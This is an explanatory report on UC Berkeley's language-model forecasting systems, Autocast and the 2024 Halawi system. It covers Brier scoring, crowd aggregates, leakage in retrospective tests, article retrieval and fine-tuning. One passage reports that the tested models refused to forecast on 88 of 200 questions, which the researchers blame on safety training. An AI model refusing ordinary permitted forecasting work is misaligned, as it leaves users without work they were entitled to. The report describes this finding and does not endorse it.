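# Language-model forecasting systems from UC Berkeley and their accuracy against human crowds

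## How forecasts are scored and who the human crowd is

Language-model forecasting systems use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to estimate the probability of future events. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built some of the first. In 2022 a group that included Andy Zou and Jacob Steinhardt released Autocast, a collection of questions from forecasting competitions on which the models of the time did far worse than people. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented a system that searches the news for articles on a question, reasons about them and combines several forecasts into one probability. They claimed that the system is nearly as accurate as the human crowd on competitive forecasting sites, and that it beats the crowd when it can choose which questions to answer. The strength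 of this claim depends on the scoring rule and on who makes up the crowd.

### What a forecasting question contains

Statistical forecasting fits a model to a series of past numbers, such as monthly inflation, and extends it. It does best where data are plentiful and the future resembles the past. Elsewhere, people use judgmental forecasting, in which they weigh news, history, rough estimates and intuition, then state a probability. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a standing test of forecasting systems, gives the example of whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years, a question with no time series to extrapolate. The Berkeley systems do judgmental forecasting, which this report calls "forecasting" from here on.

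A forecast needs a question with a checkable answer. Halawi and colleagues give an example from April 2023 of a binary question, one answered Yes or No: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" Forecasters also learn from a background paragraph that SpaceX received a launch license for the rocket on April 14, that a frozen valve stopped an attempt on April 17, and that Elon Musk expected to try again in a few days. Under the resolution criteria, the answer is Yes if Starship leaves the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on April 30, regardless of what happens to the rocket afterward.

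The question also has three dates. Forecasting opened on April 17 (the begin date), and the last day for forecasts was April 30 (the close date). The outcome, Yes, became known on April 20 (the resolve date). Forecasting stops at the close date or the resolve date, whichever comes first. Questions that ask whether something will happen by a certain date seldom end early except with a Yes, because a No has to wait for the deadline. Knowing that such a question ended early therefore more or less reveals the answer, which matters a good deal when forecasting systems are tested on past events.

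Clear resolution criteria are hard to write. The *FAQ* of Metaculus, a large site where people submit probabilities on public questions, lists "When will the United States collapse?" as a poor question and suggests asking instead for the country's score in a named annual report on political freedom. If the criteria don't cover what happens, the site's staff can declare the question ambiguous or annul it, which leaves no outcome to score forecasts against.

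### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast on a binary question is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the forecast f, a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Suppose one person gave Starship a 0.6 probability of lifting off and another gave it 0.9. The rocket flew, so the first scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the second scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, where lower is better. Had it stayed on the pad, the first would have scored 0.36 and the second 0.81, so the more confident forecast also risked a worse score. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is the usual baseline for a forecaster without skill. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores.

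Squaring has a useful consequence. Let the true probability of an event be p and the stated probability f. With probability p the score will be (1 − f)², and with probability 1 − p it will be f², so the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecast f does not affect the second term on the right, and the first term is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes the chance is 0.7 therefore expects to score 0.21 by forecasting 0.7, 0.25 by forecasting 0.9 and 0.30 by forecasting 1. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe.

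The leftover term p(1 − p) is the lowest score a forecaster can expect, and it depends on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and just under 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. A Brier score alone is therefore a poor measure of skill. In Halawi and colleagues' data, the crowd scored 0.104 on questions from Metaculus and 0.200 on questions from Manifold, a site where people bet on events. The gap could be because Manifold's users forecast worse or because they faced harder questions. Two forecasters can be ranked only if they answer the same questions on the same dates, since a forecast about Starship made on April 19 had more information behind it than one made on April 17.

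Accuracy, the share of forecasts that are on the right side of 50%, is easier to understand than the Brier score but is a worse measure of forecasting skill. It scores forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects the same accuracy whether she forecasts 0.7 or 1.0, so accuracy gives her no reason to report her uncertainty. The two measures can also rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. On the education and research questions in the Berkeley test, the system had higher accuracy than the crowd (80.6% against 77.8%) but a worse Brier score (0.163 against 0.129). The category is small, and neither difference is reliable.

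Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events she puts at 80% happen. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Suppose 40 of 100 questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Another says 70% on half the questions and 10% on the rest, and 35 of the first 50 events and 5 of the second 50 happen. She is just as well calibrated, but she has a better score of 0.15 because she also separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. The Brier score reflects both skills, which is a reason to report calibration separately, as Halawi and colleagues do.

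### How platforms turn many forecasts into one

Each forecasting platform combines its users' forecasts into a single probability, called the crowd aggregate, and the method varies by platform. Most comparisons between people and machines use this aggregate as the human forecast.

On Metaculus, people state probabilities. The site keeps only each person's latest prediction, gives newer predictions more weight, and takes the weighted median. According to Halawi and colleagues, the weight of the t-th forecast grows as e^√t, so the hundredth counts nearly nineteen times as much as the fiftieth. Using the median limits the effect of outliers. In Metaculus' example, three people predict 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. It would still be 60% if the lowest prediction were 1%. The site leaves bots out of the aggregate by default, so it reflects human judgment, at least to the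 extent that users do not consult language models themselves.

Good Judgment Open averages the most recent 40% of forecasts. INFER starts with a plain mean and later gives more weight to the people with the best records. Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, where users trade shares that pay out 1 if the event happens. The share price, between 0 and 1, serves as the crowd's probability. A trader who thinks Starship has a 75% chance of flying and sees a price of 0.60 will buy, which pushes the price up. Traders who stake more therefore have more influence on a market's probability, whereas Metaculus gives more weight to people who forecast recently. If hardly anyone trades in a market, its price may reflect one or two people's opinions, so Halawi and colleagues dropped Manifold and Polymarket questions with few forecasts or little trading.

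The aggregate tends to beat most of the people in it because their errors partly cancel. With squared errors, the mean forecast scores better than its members do on average, by an amount equal to the variance of their forecasts. The mean forecast of the same three people is about 53%. If the event happens, they score 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, which averages 0.28, and the mean forecast scores 0.22. If it does not happen, they average 0.35 and the mean forecast scores 0.28. Alex and Bailey beat the mean only in the first case, and Cedar beats it only in the second. To stay ahead over hundreds of questions, a member would have to keep leaning the right way. Metaculus adds the condition that the group must not share a bias. If everybody leans the same way, there is little disagreement to average out, and the crowd is about as wrong as its members.

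Selecting the best forecasters may not improve on the full crowd. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis of Metaculus data, compared the community prediction with predictions built from only the 5, 10, and so on up to 30 forecasters with the best past records. The smaller groups almost always did worse on average than everybody together. A system that matched the crowd aggregate would therefore be more accurate than most of the individual forecasters in it.

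### Which humans

"Human-level" can refer to at least four groups of people, and a system may outperform one group but fall well short of another.

The general public is the easiest human benchmark to beat. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online panel for research participants, and through Facebook advertisements. Each had an hour to answer 20 questions drawn from a set of 200. The researchers took the median of the answers to each question, about 49 on average. This crowd forecast, from people with no particular practice, scored 0.121.

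The next group is the platform crowd, the benchmark for the Berkeley claim. Its members choose to take part, pick the questions that interest them, receive scores and can revise their forecasts while a question stays open. Professional forecasters would rank above them. Metaculus employs a group called Pro Forecasters, recruited mainly from the top of its own leaderboards. They must have forecast at least 75 resolved questions over a year or more, in several subject areas, and regularly explained their reasoning clearly.

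The term "superforecaster" comes from the political scientist Philip Tetlock and refers to people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a later forecasting system, describes them as rare and says that subject experts often forecast poorly even in their own fields. Karger and colleagues had 39 superforecasters answer questions from the same set of 200 over nine days. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss them. The median of their forecasts, about eight per question, scored 0.096.

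The gap between 0.121 and 0.096 is the best measure here of how much the choice of humans matters, because both groups were given the same questions. It is less certain where the two middle groups rank, since neither took part in that comparison. Metaculus's finding that a select few do worse than the whole community may not apply to its professionals. That analysis only recombined forecasts that good forecasters had happened to make on the site, whereas Metaculus pays its professionals to work through a given set of questions.

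*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies define "superforecaster-level" in slightly different ways, and that recent ones use the term for the pooled forecast of several experts. A pooled forecast is harder to beat than a typical member's forecast, so a program could outscore most superforecasters individually and still lose to their median.

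### The knowledge cutoff and two kinds of test

A language model that answers a July 2023 Metaculus question a year later may have been trained on news from August, which the people forecasting in July could not have seen. Developers therefore state a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data should end. OpenAI gives April 2023 for one of the two versions of GPT-4 in the Berkeley system and September 2021 for the other.

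Halawi and colleagues tested the system only on questions that opened on or after June 1, 2023, and had since been resolved. They had it search a news archive for articles published before a chosen date, treating that date as the present. This kind of retrospective test, also called backtesting, let them score 914 test questions without waiting for the outcomes. The comparison with the crowd is uneven, however, because the crowd made its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, while the researchers had to keep known outcomes from the system. Information about those outcomes can leak in through the training data or the search.

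In a live test, the system forecasts events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so no answers can leak. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench this way. But live forecasts take time to score. ForecastBench's questions on economic and other data series come due in seven days to ten years, and by the time enough answers are in, developers may have replaced the models that made the forecasts.

A fixed set of past questions stops being useful for retrospective tests once newer models have training data from after the questions resolved. By the time of the second Berkeley project, the cutoffs of newer models had moved past 2022, so its team could not reuse Autocast and had to collect new questions. Those questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and Karger and colleagues noted within the year that the latest models already had later cutoffs.

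## Autocast, the 2022 benchmark on which language models trailed the crowd

Halawi and colleagues adopted Autocast's method of testing on past events. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), Zou, Xiao and colleagues paired Autocast's questions with an archive of dated news. Seven of the ten authors were at Berkeley, including Andy Zou, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks. Their best language model answered 65.4% of the true/false questions correctly, compared with 92.4% for the crowd and 50% for guessing.

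Earlier attempts had problems with both their questions and their dates. ForecastQA, a 2021 dataset, used questions that crowdworkers without forecasting experience had written from news articles. Many made little sense, such as "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?" The people who supplied its human scores also answered after the events had happened. Another experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on Metaculus questions without filtering them by date, so some of the answers were already in the model's training data.

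### Past questions and dated news

Zou and colleagues built Autocast by collecting all the available questions from three forecasting platforms: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, which later became INFER. The dataset has 6,707 questions, of which about 3,000 had not yet resolved. Some were binary (will a Tesla demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021?) and some multiple-choice (how many Supreme Court vacancies will arise in 2021?). Others called for a number or a date, such as Vladimir Putin's approval rating three months after a potential invasion of Ukraine. Politics made up 31% of the questions. Each question comes with background, resolution criteria and a record of how the crowd's forecast changed while the question was open.

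The authors then doubled the number of true/false questions by adding the negation of each one. A version of GPT-3 wrote the negations, and the authors checked them by hand. A model that always answers No therefore gets exactly half right, however many of the original events happened.

Autocast divides its questions into training and test sets by date. Machine-learning researchers usually divide examples at random, but a model trained on "Will President Biden pass the stimulus?" would have a strong hint about who won the 2020 election. The training set contains questions that closed or resolved before May 11, 2021, and the test set contains 1,292 resolved questions from the following year, 775 of them true/false. Splitting by date also meant that the topics changed between training and testing, as they do for real forecasters. Social questions, a category that includes COVID-19, rose from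 12.6% of the training set to 28.2% of the test set.

The news archive contains more than 200 gigabytes of articles from 2016 to mid-2022, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and sorted by publication date. The dates allow retrospective tests, which the paper calls "retrodiction". Halawi and colleagues cite Autocast for this idea, though they searched commercial news services instead of a fixed archive.

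Besides saving time, the method lets a model practice forecasting on past events. If its training data stops early enough, a model can learn from estimating how likely the Soviet Union's collapse looked in 1980, while a person can't learn much from this because she already knows the outcome.

### The models and how they read articles

Zou and colleagues tested small models of four designs, each in three sizes. The largest had 4.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the GPT-3 model that wrote the negations had 175 billion.

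UnifiedQA-v2, a model trained on many kinds of question answering, answered the forecasting questions without any further training. T5, a general-purpose language model, was first fine-tuned on the Autocast training questions. Neither model was given any news. T5's original training data came from before 2020, so it had to answer questions about 2021 and 2022 using outdated information.

The other two designs added retrieval. For each day a question was open, a standard keyword search called BM25 found articles that shared words with the question, and another model re-ranked them by reading each one alongside the question. One design, FiD Static, used the ten best articles from the whole period, each cut to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words). T5 encoded each article separately, paired with the question, and then used all ten encodings to produce one answer. "FiD" stands for Fusion-in-Decoder,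 because the articles are combined only in the decoder, the part of the model that writes the answer.

For each day, FiD Temporal passed FiD Static's encoding of the top news article to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which then updated its forecast. The training target for each day was the average of the crowd's forecast and the eventual outcome. If the crowd's forecast was 60% and the event later happened, the target was 80%.

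### Effects of retrieval and model size

The table gives the results for the largest model of each design. Numerical error is the average distance from the right answer, as a percentage of the range of permitted answers, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | News provided | True/false accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50.0% | 22.1% | 34.5% |
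| UnifiedQA-v2 (2.8 billion) | None | 54.9% | 25.1% | Not tested |
| T5 (2.8 billion) | None | 60.0% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| FiD Static (2.8 billion) | Ten articles | 65.4% | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| FiD Temporal (4.3 billion) | One article a day | 62.9% | 36.9% | 19.5% |
| Crowd | Whatever forecasters found | 92.4% | 81.0% | 8.5% |

News articles helped larger models more than smaller ones. On true/false questions, FiD Static beat T5 by less than one point among the smallest models (62.0% against 61.3%) and by more than five points among the largest. Size alone did little for T5, whose smallest version did slightly better on these questions than its largest. Zou and colleagues suggest that bigger models learn to extract more from the articles. The results fit that explanation, but the evidence is weak because the last step up in size gained FiD Static only 1.3 points, or about ten of the 775 questions.

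FiD Temporal's extra training on crowd forecasts improved its calibration but not its overall accuracy. On true/false and multiple-choice questions together, the calibration error was 40% for the largest FiD Static model, 17% for FiD Temporal and 8% for the crowd.

### What the crowd's 92% includes

The crowd figure is the accuracy of the last aggregate forecast before each question closed, when the crowd had the most information. The original paper gives it as 92.4%, and Halawi and colleagues give it as 92.8%. Among questions open for at least two months, the crowd's score rose steadily over the last sixty days as polls came in and events unfolded.

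The comparison with the models is still reasonable, since they could also use articles published up to the day a question closed or resolved. But the crowd's 92.4% accuracy overstates how well people forecast events further in advance. In the later Berkeley test, which used different questions and averaged over several dates while each question was open, the crowd was right 77.0% of the time.

### IntervalQA, a test of numerical calibration

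Forecasting a number is harder to score than forecasting Yes or No, especially when the answer could be as small as 3 or as large as 300 million. Autocast had fewer than 1,000 numerical training questions, too few to teach a model how uncertain to be across such a range. The Autocast paper therefore introduced a second dataset, IntervalQA, with tens of thousands of numerical questions about fixed facts rather than future events, taken from existing tests of trivia, mathematics and general knowledge.

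A model answers each question with a best guess and a set of confidence intervals, from 50% to 95%. If it is well calibrated, its 80% intervals contain the right answer 80% of the time. The authors also wanted this to hold for small and large numbers separately, so they sorted the questions by the size of the answer and divided them into equal groups. For a confidence level c, with p the share of answers in a group that fall inside the model's intervals, the error is

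error at level c = √(average over groups of (p − c)²)

The final measure is the average over all confidence levels. Suppose a model's 80% intervals contain every small answer but only 60% of the large ones. If the two groups are the same size, the intervals contain 80% of answers overall, which matches the confidence level, but the formula gives an error of 20 points.

The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of DeBERTa-v3, another language model, on this task. Calibration error fell from 19.1% for the smallest, with 22 million parameters, to 13.5% for the largest, with 304 million, and the typical interval became much narrower. Even the best model was far from calibrated, although the answers to its questions already existed.

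### The competition and AutoCast++

A public Autocast competition followed, running from September 14, 2022, to April 17, 2023. It ranked teams by their best submission on a score that combined the question types. According to Halawi and colleagues, the competition had a large prize pool, and no machine-learning system came close to the human forecasters. They don't give the winning scores, so it is unclear how far the best team improved on the original models.

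The best published follow-up they cite is *AutoCast++* (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023), from researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Borealis AI. *AutoCast++* kept the Fusion-in-Decoder design and mainly changed which articles the model received. Keyword search first picked 50 articles, and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo then rated each one's relevance to the question from 0 to 4, several times over. The researchers multiplied the average rating by a score that favored recent news, kept the top ten articles and had gpt-3.5-turbo summarize them.

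This raised true/false accuracy to 67.9% and multiple-choice accuracy to 44.1% in the largest version. The paper's headline gains of 8% and 48% are relative improvements for the smallest version, which went from 62.0% to 66.7% on true/false questions and from 29.6% to 43.8% on multiple choice. Most of that version's gain came from the ratings and summaries, which alone brought the original small model to 65.5% and 42.1%. Making the model fourteen times larger added only about one point on true/false questions, and giving a model 100 articles instead of ten made it slightly worse.

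An example from the paper suggests one reason better ranking helped. The question was how many hurricanes of Category 4 or above would occur in the Atlantic between July 5 and November 30, 2019. The new ranking turned up a November 29 article that looked back on the season and named two Category 5 hurricanes, Dorian and Lorenzo, and the correct answer was two. A model given that article could answer mostly by reading it, with little forecasting. The crowd could have read the same article before the question closed, so this isn't leakage. Still, some of the improvement on Autocast probably came from finding reports of things that had already happened.

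### Why the models fell short

T5 comes close to human scores on tests such as answering questions about a passage, so Zou and colleagues did not think their models were simply poor readers. They expected large gains from making better use of the retrieved articles, and further gains from better search. Yan and colleagues blamed the search more, because matching words does not distinguish an article that helps answer a question from one on the same general topic. Their results partly support this, but better articles closed only 2.5 points of a 27-point gap on true/false questions, so poor search can't have been the main problem.

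Halawi and colleagues add that earlier systems answered without writing out any reasoning. Newer models can weigh the arguments for Yes and No in writing and revise a first estimate before committing to it. They can also write their own search queries, and their knowledge is more recent than T5's. But they still need news. Without any articles, most of the fourteen newer models that Halawi and colleagues tried did about as badly as someone who always says 50%, or worse.

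Newer models might also have seen the outcomes of Autocast's questions in training. Yan and colleagues therefore used T5 as their forecaster, though they did not apply the same caution to gpt-3.5-turbo, which only selected and summarized articles. Evidence about current systems has to come from newer questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by Metaculus, the site's professional forecasters were still beating individual bots as of May 2026.

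## How the 2024 Berkeley system makes a forecast

The Autocast models answered in a single step from the articles. Halawi and colleagues split the task into the stages a careful human forecaster goes through. Their system searches the news and selects and summarizes the useful articles. It then writes down reasons for Yes and No and gives a probability. It does this last step six times and combines the six probabilities into one.

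The system uses three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, by far the cheapest, rates and summarizes the articles. GPT-4-1106-Preview, which OpenAI released in November 2023, writes the search queries and three of the six forecasts. GPT-4-0613, an older version further trained on examples of successful forecasts, writes the other three.

### The questions

The team collected 48,754 questions from 2015 to 2024 and about 7.2 million forecasts people had made on them. Half of the questions came from Manifold, a quarter from Polymarket, and the rest from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and INFER. In the conference version of the paper, Halawi and colleagues give a total of 50,343, but their figures for the five platforms add up to 48,754. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) released the whole collection in *Raw Dataset from "Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models"*.

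About 33,700 of the questions were binary, but many were unsuitable for forecasting. The researchers had GPT-3.5 flag ill-defined or overly personal questions, giving it examples such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?" and "Heads or tails", and then checked the rest by hand. They also dropped thinly traded market questions and split multiple-choice questions into binary ones.

Every test question opened after June 1, 2023, and every question used to build the system resolved before then. As a last filter, the team discarded questions that were open both before and after that date, which left 5,516, about one in nine of the original collection.

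| Set | Metaculus | Good Judgment Open | INFER | Polymarket | Manifold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,576 | 806 | 52 | 70 | 1,258 | 3,762 |
| Validation | 230 | 161 | 50 | 229 | 170 | 840 |
| Test | 275 | 38 | 4 | 300 | 297 | 914 |

The team fine-tuned the model on examples from the training questions, used the validation questions to choose prompts and other settings, and kept the test questions for the final score. Prediction markets account for 35% of the training questions but 65% of the test questions, so the fine-tuned model learned mainly from sites where people state probabilities and was then tested mostly on market questions.

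Test questions had to open after June 1, 2023, and resolve by early 2024, which favored short questions. The average question was scheduled to stay open for about 70 days and resolved after 42. The system's results therefore apply to events weeks or months away rather than years.

### Simulated forecast dates

For each question, the system makes forecasts as of up to five dates. On each date it starts again, and it can search only for articles published between the day the question opened and that date. Halawi and colleagues call these retrieval dates and set them with a formula:

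retrieval date k = begin date + (close date − begin date − 1)^(k/5), for k = 1 to 5

The Starship question opened on April 17, 2023, and was due to close 13 days later, on April 30, so the number in the parentheses is 12. The first date falls 12^(1/5) = 1.6 days after opening, and the last falls 12 days after opening, one day before the close. The table also gives the dates for a question of average length.

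| k | Days after opening, Starship | Calendar date, Starship | Days after opening, 70-day question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | April 18 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | April 19 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4.4 | April 21 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 7.3 | April 24 | 29.6 |
| 5 | 12.0 | April 29 | 69.0 |

The dates bunch near the start because people forecast most actively soon after a question opens, and because some questions have close dates long after the outcome is known. Starship flew on April 20, so the team would drop the last three dates and keep only the forecasts for April 18 and 19. On average, 86% of a question's dates remain after this rule is applied.

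Halawi and colleagues average the Brier scores within each question and then across questions. If the system had given Starship a probability of 0.6 on April 18 and 0.7 on April 19, its Brier scores would have been 0.16 and 0.09, which average to 0.125. This average would count as much as the average score from five forecasts on a longer question.

Spreading five dates between each question's opening and its resolution would give every question the same number of dates, but it would also give away answers. For the Starship question, all five dates would have fallen between April 17 and April 20, at least ten days before the deadline. If the rocket had stayed on the ground, the question would have run to April 30, and the dates would have covered the full two weeks. When all the simulated dates for a question of the form "Will this happen by April 30?" come early, the question must have ended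 early, which nearly always means the answer was Yes. Because the system receives both the simulated date and the close date, a model could learn from past questions to answer Yes whenever much of the time remained, without knowing anything about the subject.

Setting the dates by the close date avoids this, because forecasters know the close date from the start. Dropping dates after the resolution is also harmless. The system could infer from a forecast date of April 24 that Starship hadn't yet flown, but anyone forecasting that day would have known that too.

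### Finding the articles

The system first uses two different prompts to have GPT-4-1106-Preview write search queries. With one, the model directly writes short queries that could help answer the question. With the other, it first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes queries for those. For an election, the direct prompt leads to searches for polls, while the sub-questions add campaign finance, the economy and foreign affairs. The model writes six queries, and the system adds the text of the question as a seventh.

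The system sends each query to Google News and NewsCatcher, which the team chose from five news services that let users limit a search by publication date. To compare the five, the team searched for the previous day's news on 24 open questions and had GPT-4 rate the articles for relevance. Google News scored a total of 39 points and NewsCatcher 35, while the others scored 30.5, 23.5 and 16.5. The trial was small and tested how well the services find recent news, but the system mostly needs them to find old news.

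The system takes the top ten English-language articles from each service for each query, so it can gather more than a hundred. It also opens links in the question's background text, but only if they lead to news articles dated within the permitted period. The team left out links from the comments under the questions because people may have posted them after the outcome.

GPT-3.5-Turbo then rates each article from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (most relevant), and the system discards anything rated 3 or below. To save money, GPT-3.5 sees only the title and the first 250 words. The researchers compared this shortcut with GPT-4's ratings of the full text for 169 articles. The shortcut reduced the cost by about 70% and caught 73% of the articles that GPT-4 considered relevant. Of the articles it kept, GPT-4 considered 65% relevant. Halawi and colleagues describe these recall and precision figures as high,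 which is generous.

Rating articles by title alone would have let empty ones through, because the system's software sometimes fetched only an error message or a paywall notice under a promising headline.

Finally, GPT-3.5 shortens each remaining article to at most 100 words, with instructions to keep any detail that bears on the question. The system ranks these summaries by relevance and passes the top 15 to the forecasting models. These models therefore read at most about 1,500 words of news per question, all of which GPT-3.5 has selected and rewritten.

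### Reasoning on a scratchpad

Halawi and colleagues first tested language models without giving them any news. The models sometimes misunderstood the question and were often overconfident. Some also refused to answer, and even with the prompt that drew the fewest refusals, the models declined to forecast on an average of 88 out of 200 sampled questions. The team suspected that safety training had made the models unwilling to guess about the future.

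The system's main prompt addresses these failures with a scratchpad, a set of steps that the model must write out before its answer. After the question, its background, the resolution criteria and the article summaries, the researchers ask the model to do the following:

1. Rephrase the question and expand it, without losing any information.
2. Give a few reasons why the answer might be No, and rate the strength of each.
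3. Do the same for Yes.
4. Weigh the reasons together, "like a superforecaster (e.g. Nate Silver)".
5. Give an initial probability.
6. Consider whether this is too confident or not confident enough, and whether anything is missing, such as the base rate (how often events of this kind happen).
7. Give a final probability.

Several of these steps follow advice for human forecasters. People who look only for reasons to expect an event tend to overestimate its chances, so the model has to list reasons on both sides. The strength ratings keep three weak reasons from outweighing one strong one. In step 6, the model can revise its first estimate before giving a final one.

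The prompt also includes the current date and the close date, so the model can work out how much time is left. The published prompts are inconsistent about the current date. The general template uses the simulated date, while the best-scoring prompt uses the day the question opened. The latter seems likely to be a mistake in the printed text. If the team had run the system that way, the model would have read articles from after the supposed current date and overestimated the time remaining.

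One forecast in the paper is about Reddit, which planned to start charging software developers for heavy use of its data on July 1, 2023. The question was whether Reddit would announce a change or delay before then. On June 14, a day after the question opened, the fine-tuned model listed the chief executive's firm public statements as a strong reason for No, along with an internal memo in which he predicted that the protests would pass. For Yes, it gave moderate weight to the risk that users and developers would leave, and little weight to Reddit's talks with individual organizations. It forecast a 20% chance, while the crowd was at 40%. Reddit did not change course, so the model scored 0.04 and the crowd 0.16. Halawi and colleagues chose this example by hand to illustrate how the system works, so it isn't evidence of the system's overall accuracy.

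### Fine-tuning on forecasts that beat the crowd

Forecasters rarely write down their reasoning in detail, so the researchers had few human examples to train a model on and used language models to generate more. For each question, they ran the search twice with different settings to get two sets of articles. They gave each set to GPT-4-1106-Preview and to Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model that did better on some questions, and used four scratchpad prompts with each model. This produced 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 candidate answers per question, each with written reasoning and a probability.

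The researchers kept a candidate only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd and was within 0.15 of the crowd's forecast. For example, the crowd's probability for Starship was around 0.70 for much of April 18. Since the rocket flew, a candidate forecast of 0.60 would fail because it is less accurate than the crowd's, while 0.80 would pass. A forecast of 0.90 would be the most accurate, but it would fail because it is more than 0.15 from the crowd's. Of the 73,632 candidates, 13,253 (18%) passed.

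These totals don't quite fit the described method. Halawi and colleagues write that they generated answers for the training questions at every retrieval date, which would give well over 200,000 candidates. But 73,632 is exactly 16 times 4,602, the number of training and validation questions combined. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the team used one date per question and included the validation questions. If so, the validation scores would overstate the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while the test scores would be unaffected.

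In the last step, the researchers replaced each candidate's probability with the average of that probability and the crowd's, but left the model's reasoning unchanged. In the Starship example, 0.80 would become 0.75. They then trained GPT-4-0613 to produce the reasoning and the new probability from the question and the article summaries. For budget reasons, they used only the 6,000 most recent examples and went through them twice. They would have preferred to train GPT-4-1106-Preview, which has more recent knowledge, but OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for it.

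The training examples left out the scratchpad instructions so that the model would learn which way of reasoning suits which question. One of the prompts behind those examples asked for a decision tree, which breaks an event into the things that must happen for it to occur, and the fine-tuned model learned to use one without instructions. When it forecast whether Israel would carry out and acknowledge a deadly attack on Iran before 2024, it considered separately whether Israel would attack, whether it would acknowledge the attack, and whether at least five people would die. Its final forecast was 15%, and the question resolved No.

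### How much of this is imitation of the crowd

The team kept only candidate forecasts that beat the crowd's and were at most 15 points from it, then halved their distance from the crowd's forecast. Because a forecast that beats the crowd's always lies between it and the true outcome, every training target is within 7.5 points of the crowd's forecast, in the direction of the true outcome.

Halawi and colleagues warn that training the model directly on outcomes instead can make it miscalibrated. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a language model learns to reproduce the answers in its training text. If all the answers are 0 or 1, it will tend to write numbers near 0 or 1, even for uncertain events.

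Keeping only the forecasts that beat the crowd has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the crowd gives 70% to a group of events, 70% of them happen, and the candidate forecasts are split evenly between 80% and 60%. The filter keeps the 80% forecasts for events that happen and the 60% forecasts for events that don't. The kept forecasts average 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74%, which is higher than the correct 70% that the candidates averaged. Averaging with the crowd brings this down to 72%. Without the 15-point limit, the error could be much larger. If half of the candidates said 100% and half said 40%, the kept forecasts would average 82%. The averaging and the limit both reduce overconfidence by pulling the targets toward the crowd.

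In this example, the model can't tell beforehand which events will happen, so it can't learn when to forecast above or below the crowd. It can only learn to give roughly the crowd's number, moved a little further from 50%. It learns more only if the articles or the reasoning contain a clue that the crowd missed. For instance, if candidates that use base rates are on the right side of the crowd more often, more of them will pass the filter, and the model will learn to reason that way.

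Fine-tuning improved the full system's Brier score on the test questions from 0.186 to 0.179, but it is hard to say how much of that gain came from better reasoning and how much from imitating the crowd. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on the crowd's forecasts alone. Such a model could have shown whether imitation was enough to produce the same gain.

The fine-tuned model learns to imitate the crowd, but it is not given the crowd's forecast on the question it is answering. It has to estimate from the articles what a crowd would probably predict, which is useful, particularly on questions that have no crowd forecast. But the filter also removes the examples in which a model's forecast differed sharply from the crowd's and was right, and those examples would best teach a model to outperform the crowd.

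The filter probably also leaves few examples in which near-certainty was justified. If the crowd gives an event 3% and it doesn't happen, only a forecast below 3% can beat the crowd, and Halawi and colleagues found that their finished system rarely gave such low numbers. If the event does happen, any forecast from just above 3% to 18% passes the filter. Among events the crowd considered very unlikely, the examples could therefore overrepresent the few that happened. The researchers attribute the system's reluctance to give extreme forecasts to safety training, but their filter may have contributed.

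The models that wrote the training examples had already been trained on text that revealed some of the outcomes. All the training questions had resolved before June 2023, and GPT-4-1106-Preview's training data run to April 2023. When the researchers asked it how the training and validation questions had turned out, and told it not to guess, it correctly answered 39% of the questions on politics and 23% of those on science and technology. A model whose training data include an outcome can write a persuasive argument for it that the articles don't support, and training on that argument would make GPT-4-0613's forecasts more confident than the evidence justifies. The 15-point limit removes many of these cases, since a model that can recall the answer will often give a forecast far from the crowd's. It doesn't remove them when the crowd was already nearly right.

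### Combining six forecasts

For the final forecast, GPT-4-1106-Preview answers with each of the three best scratchpad prompts. The fine-tuned model answers three times with the same input, at a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 0.5, so its answers differ somewhat. The combination gives the system both GPT-4-1106-Preview's more recent knowledge and the fine-tuned model's training in forecasting.

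The system combines the six probabilities into a weighted average, which Halawi and colleagues call a trimmed mean. An ordinary trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, but with only six forecasts, the researchers chose to keep them all. Each forecast starts with a weight of 1/6. The system then halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and divides the weight it removed equally among the other five.

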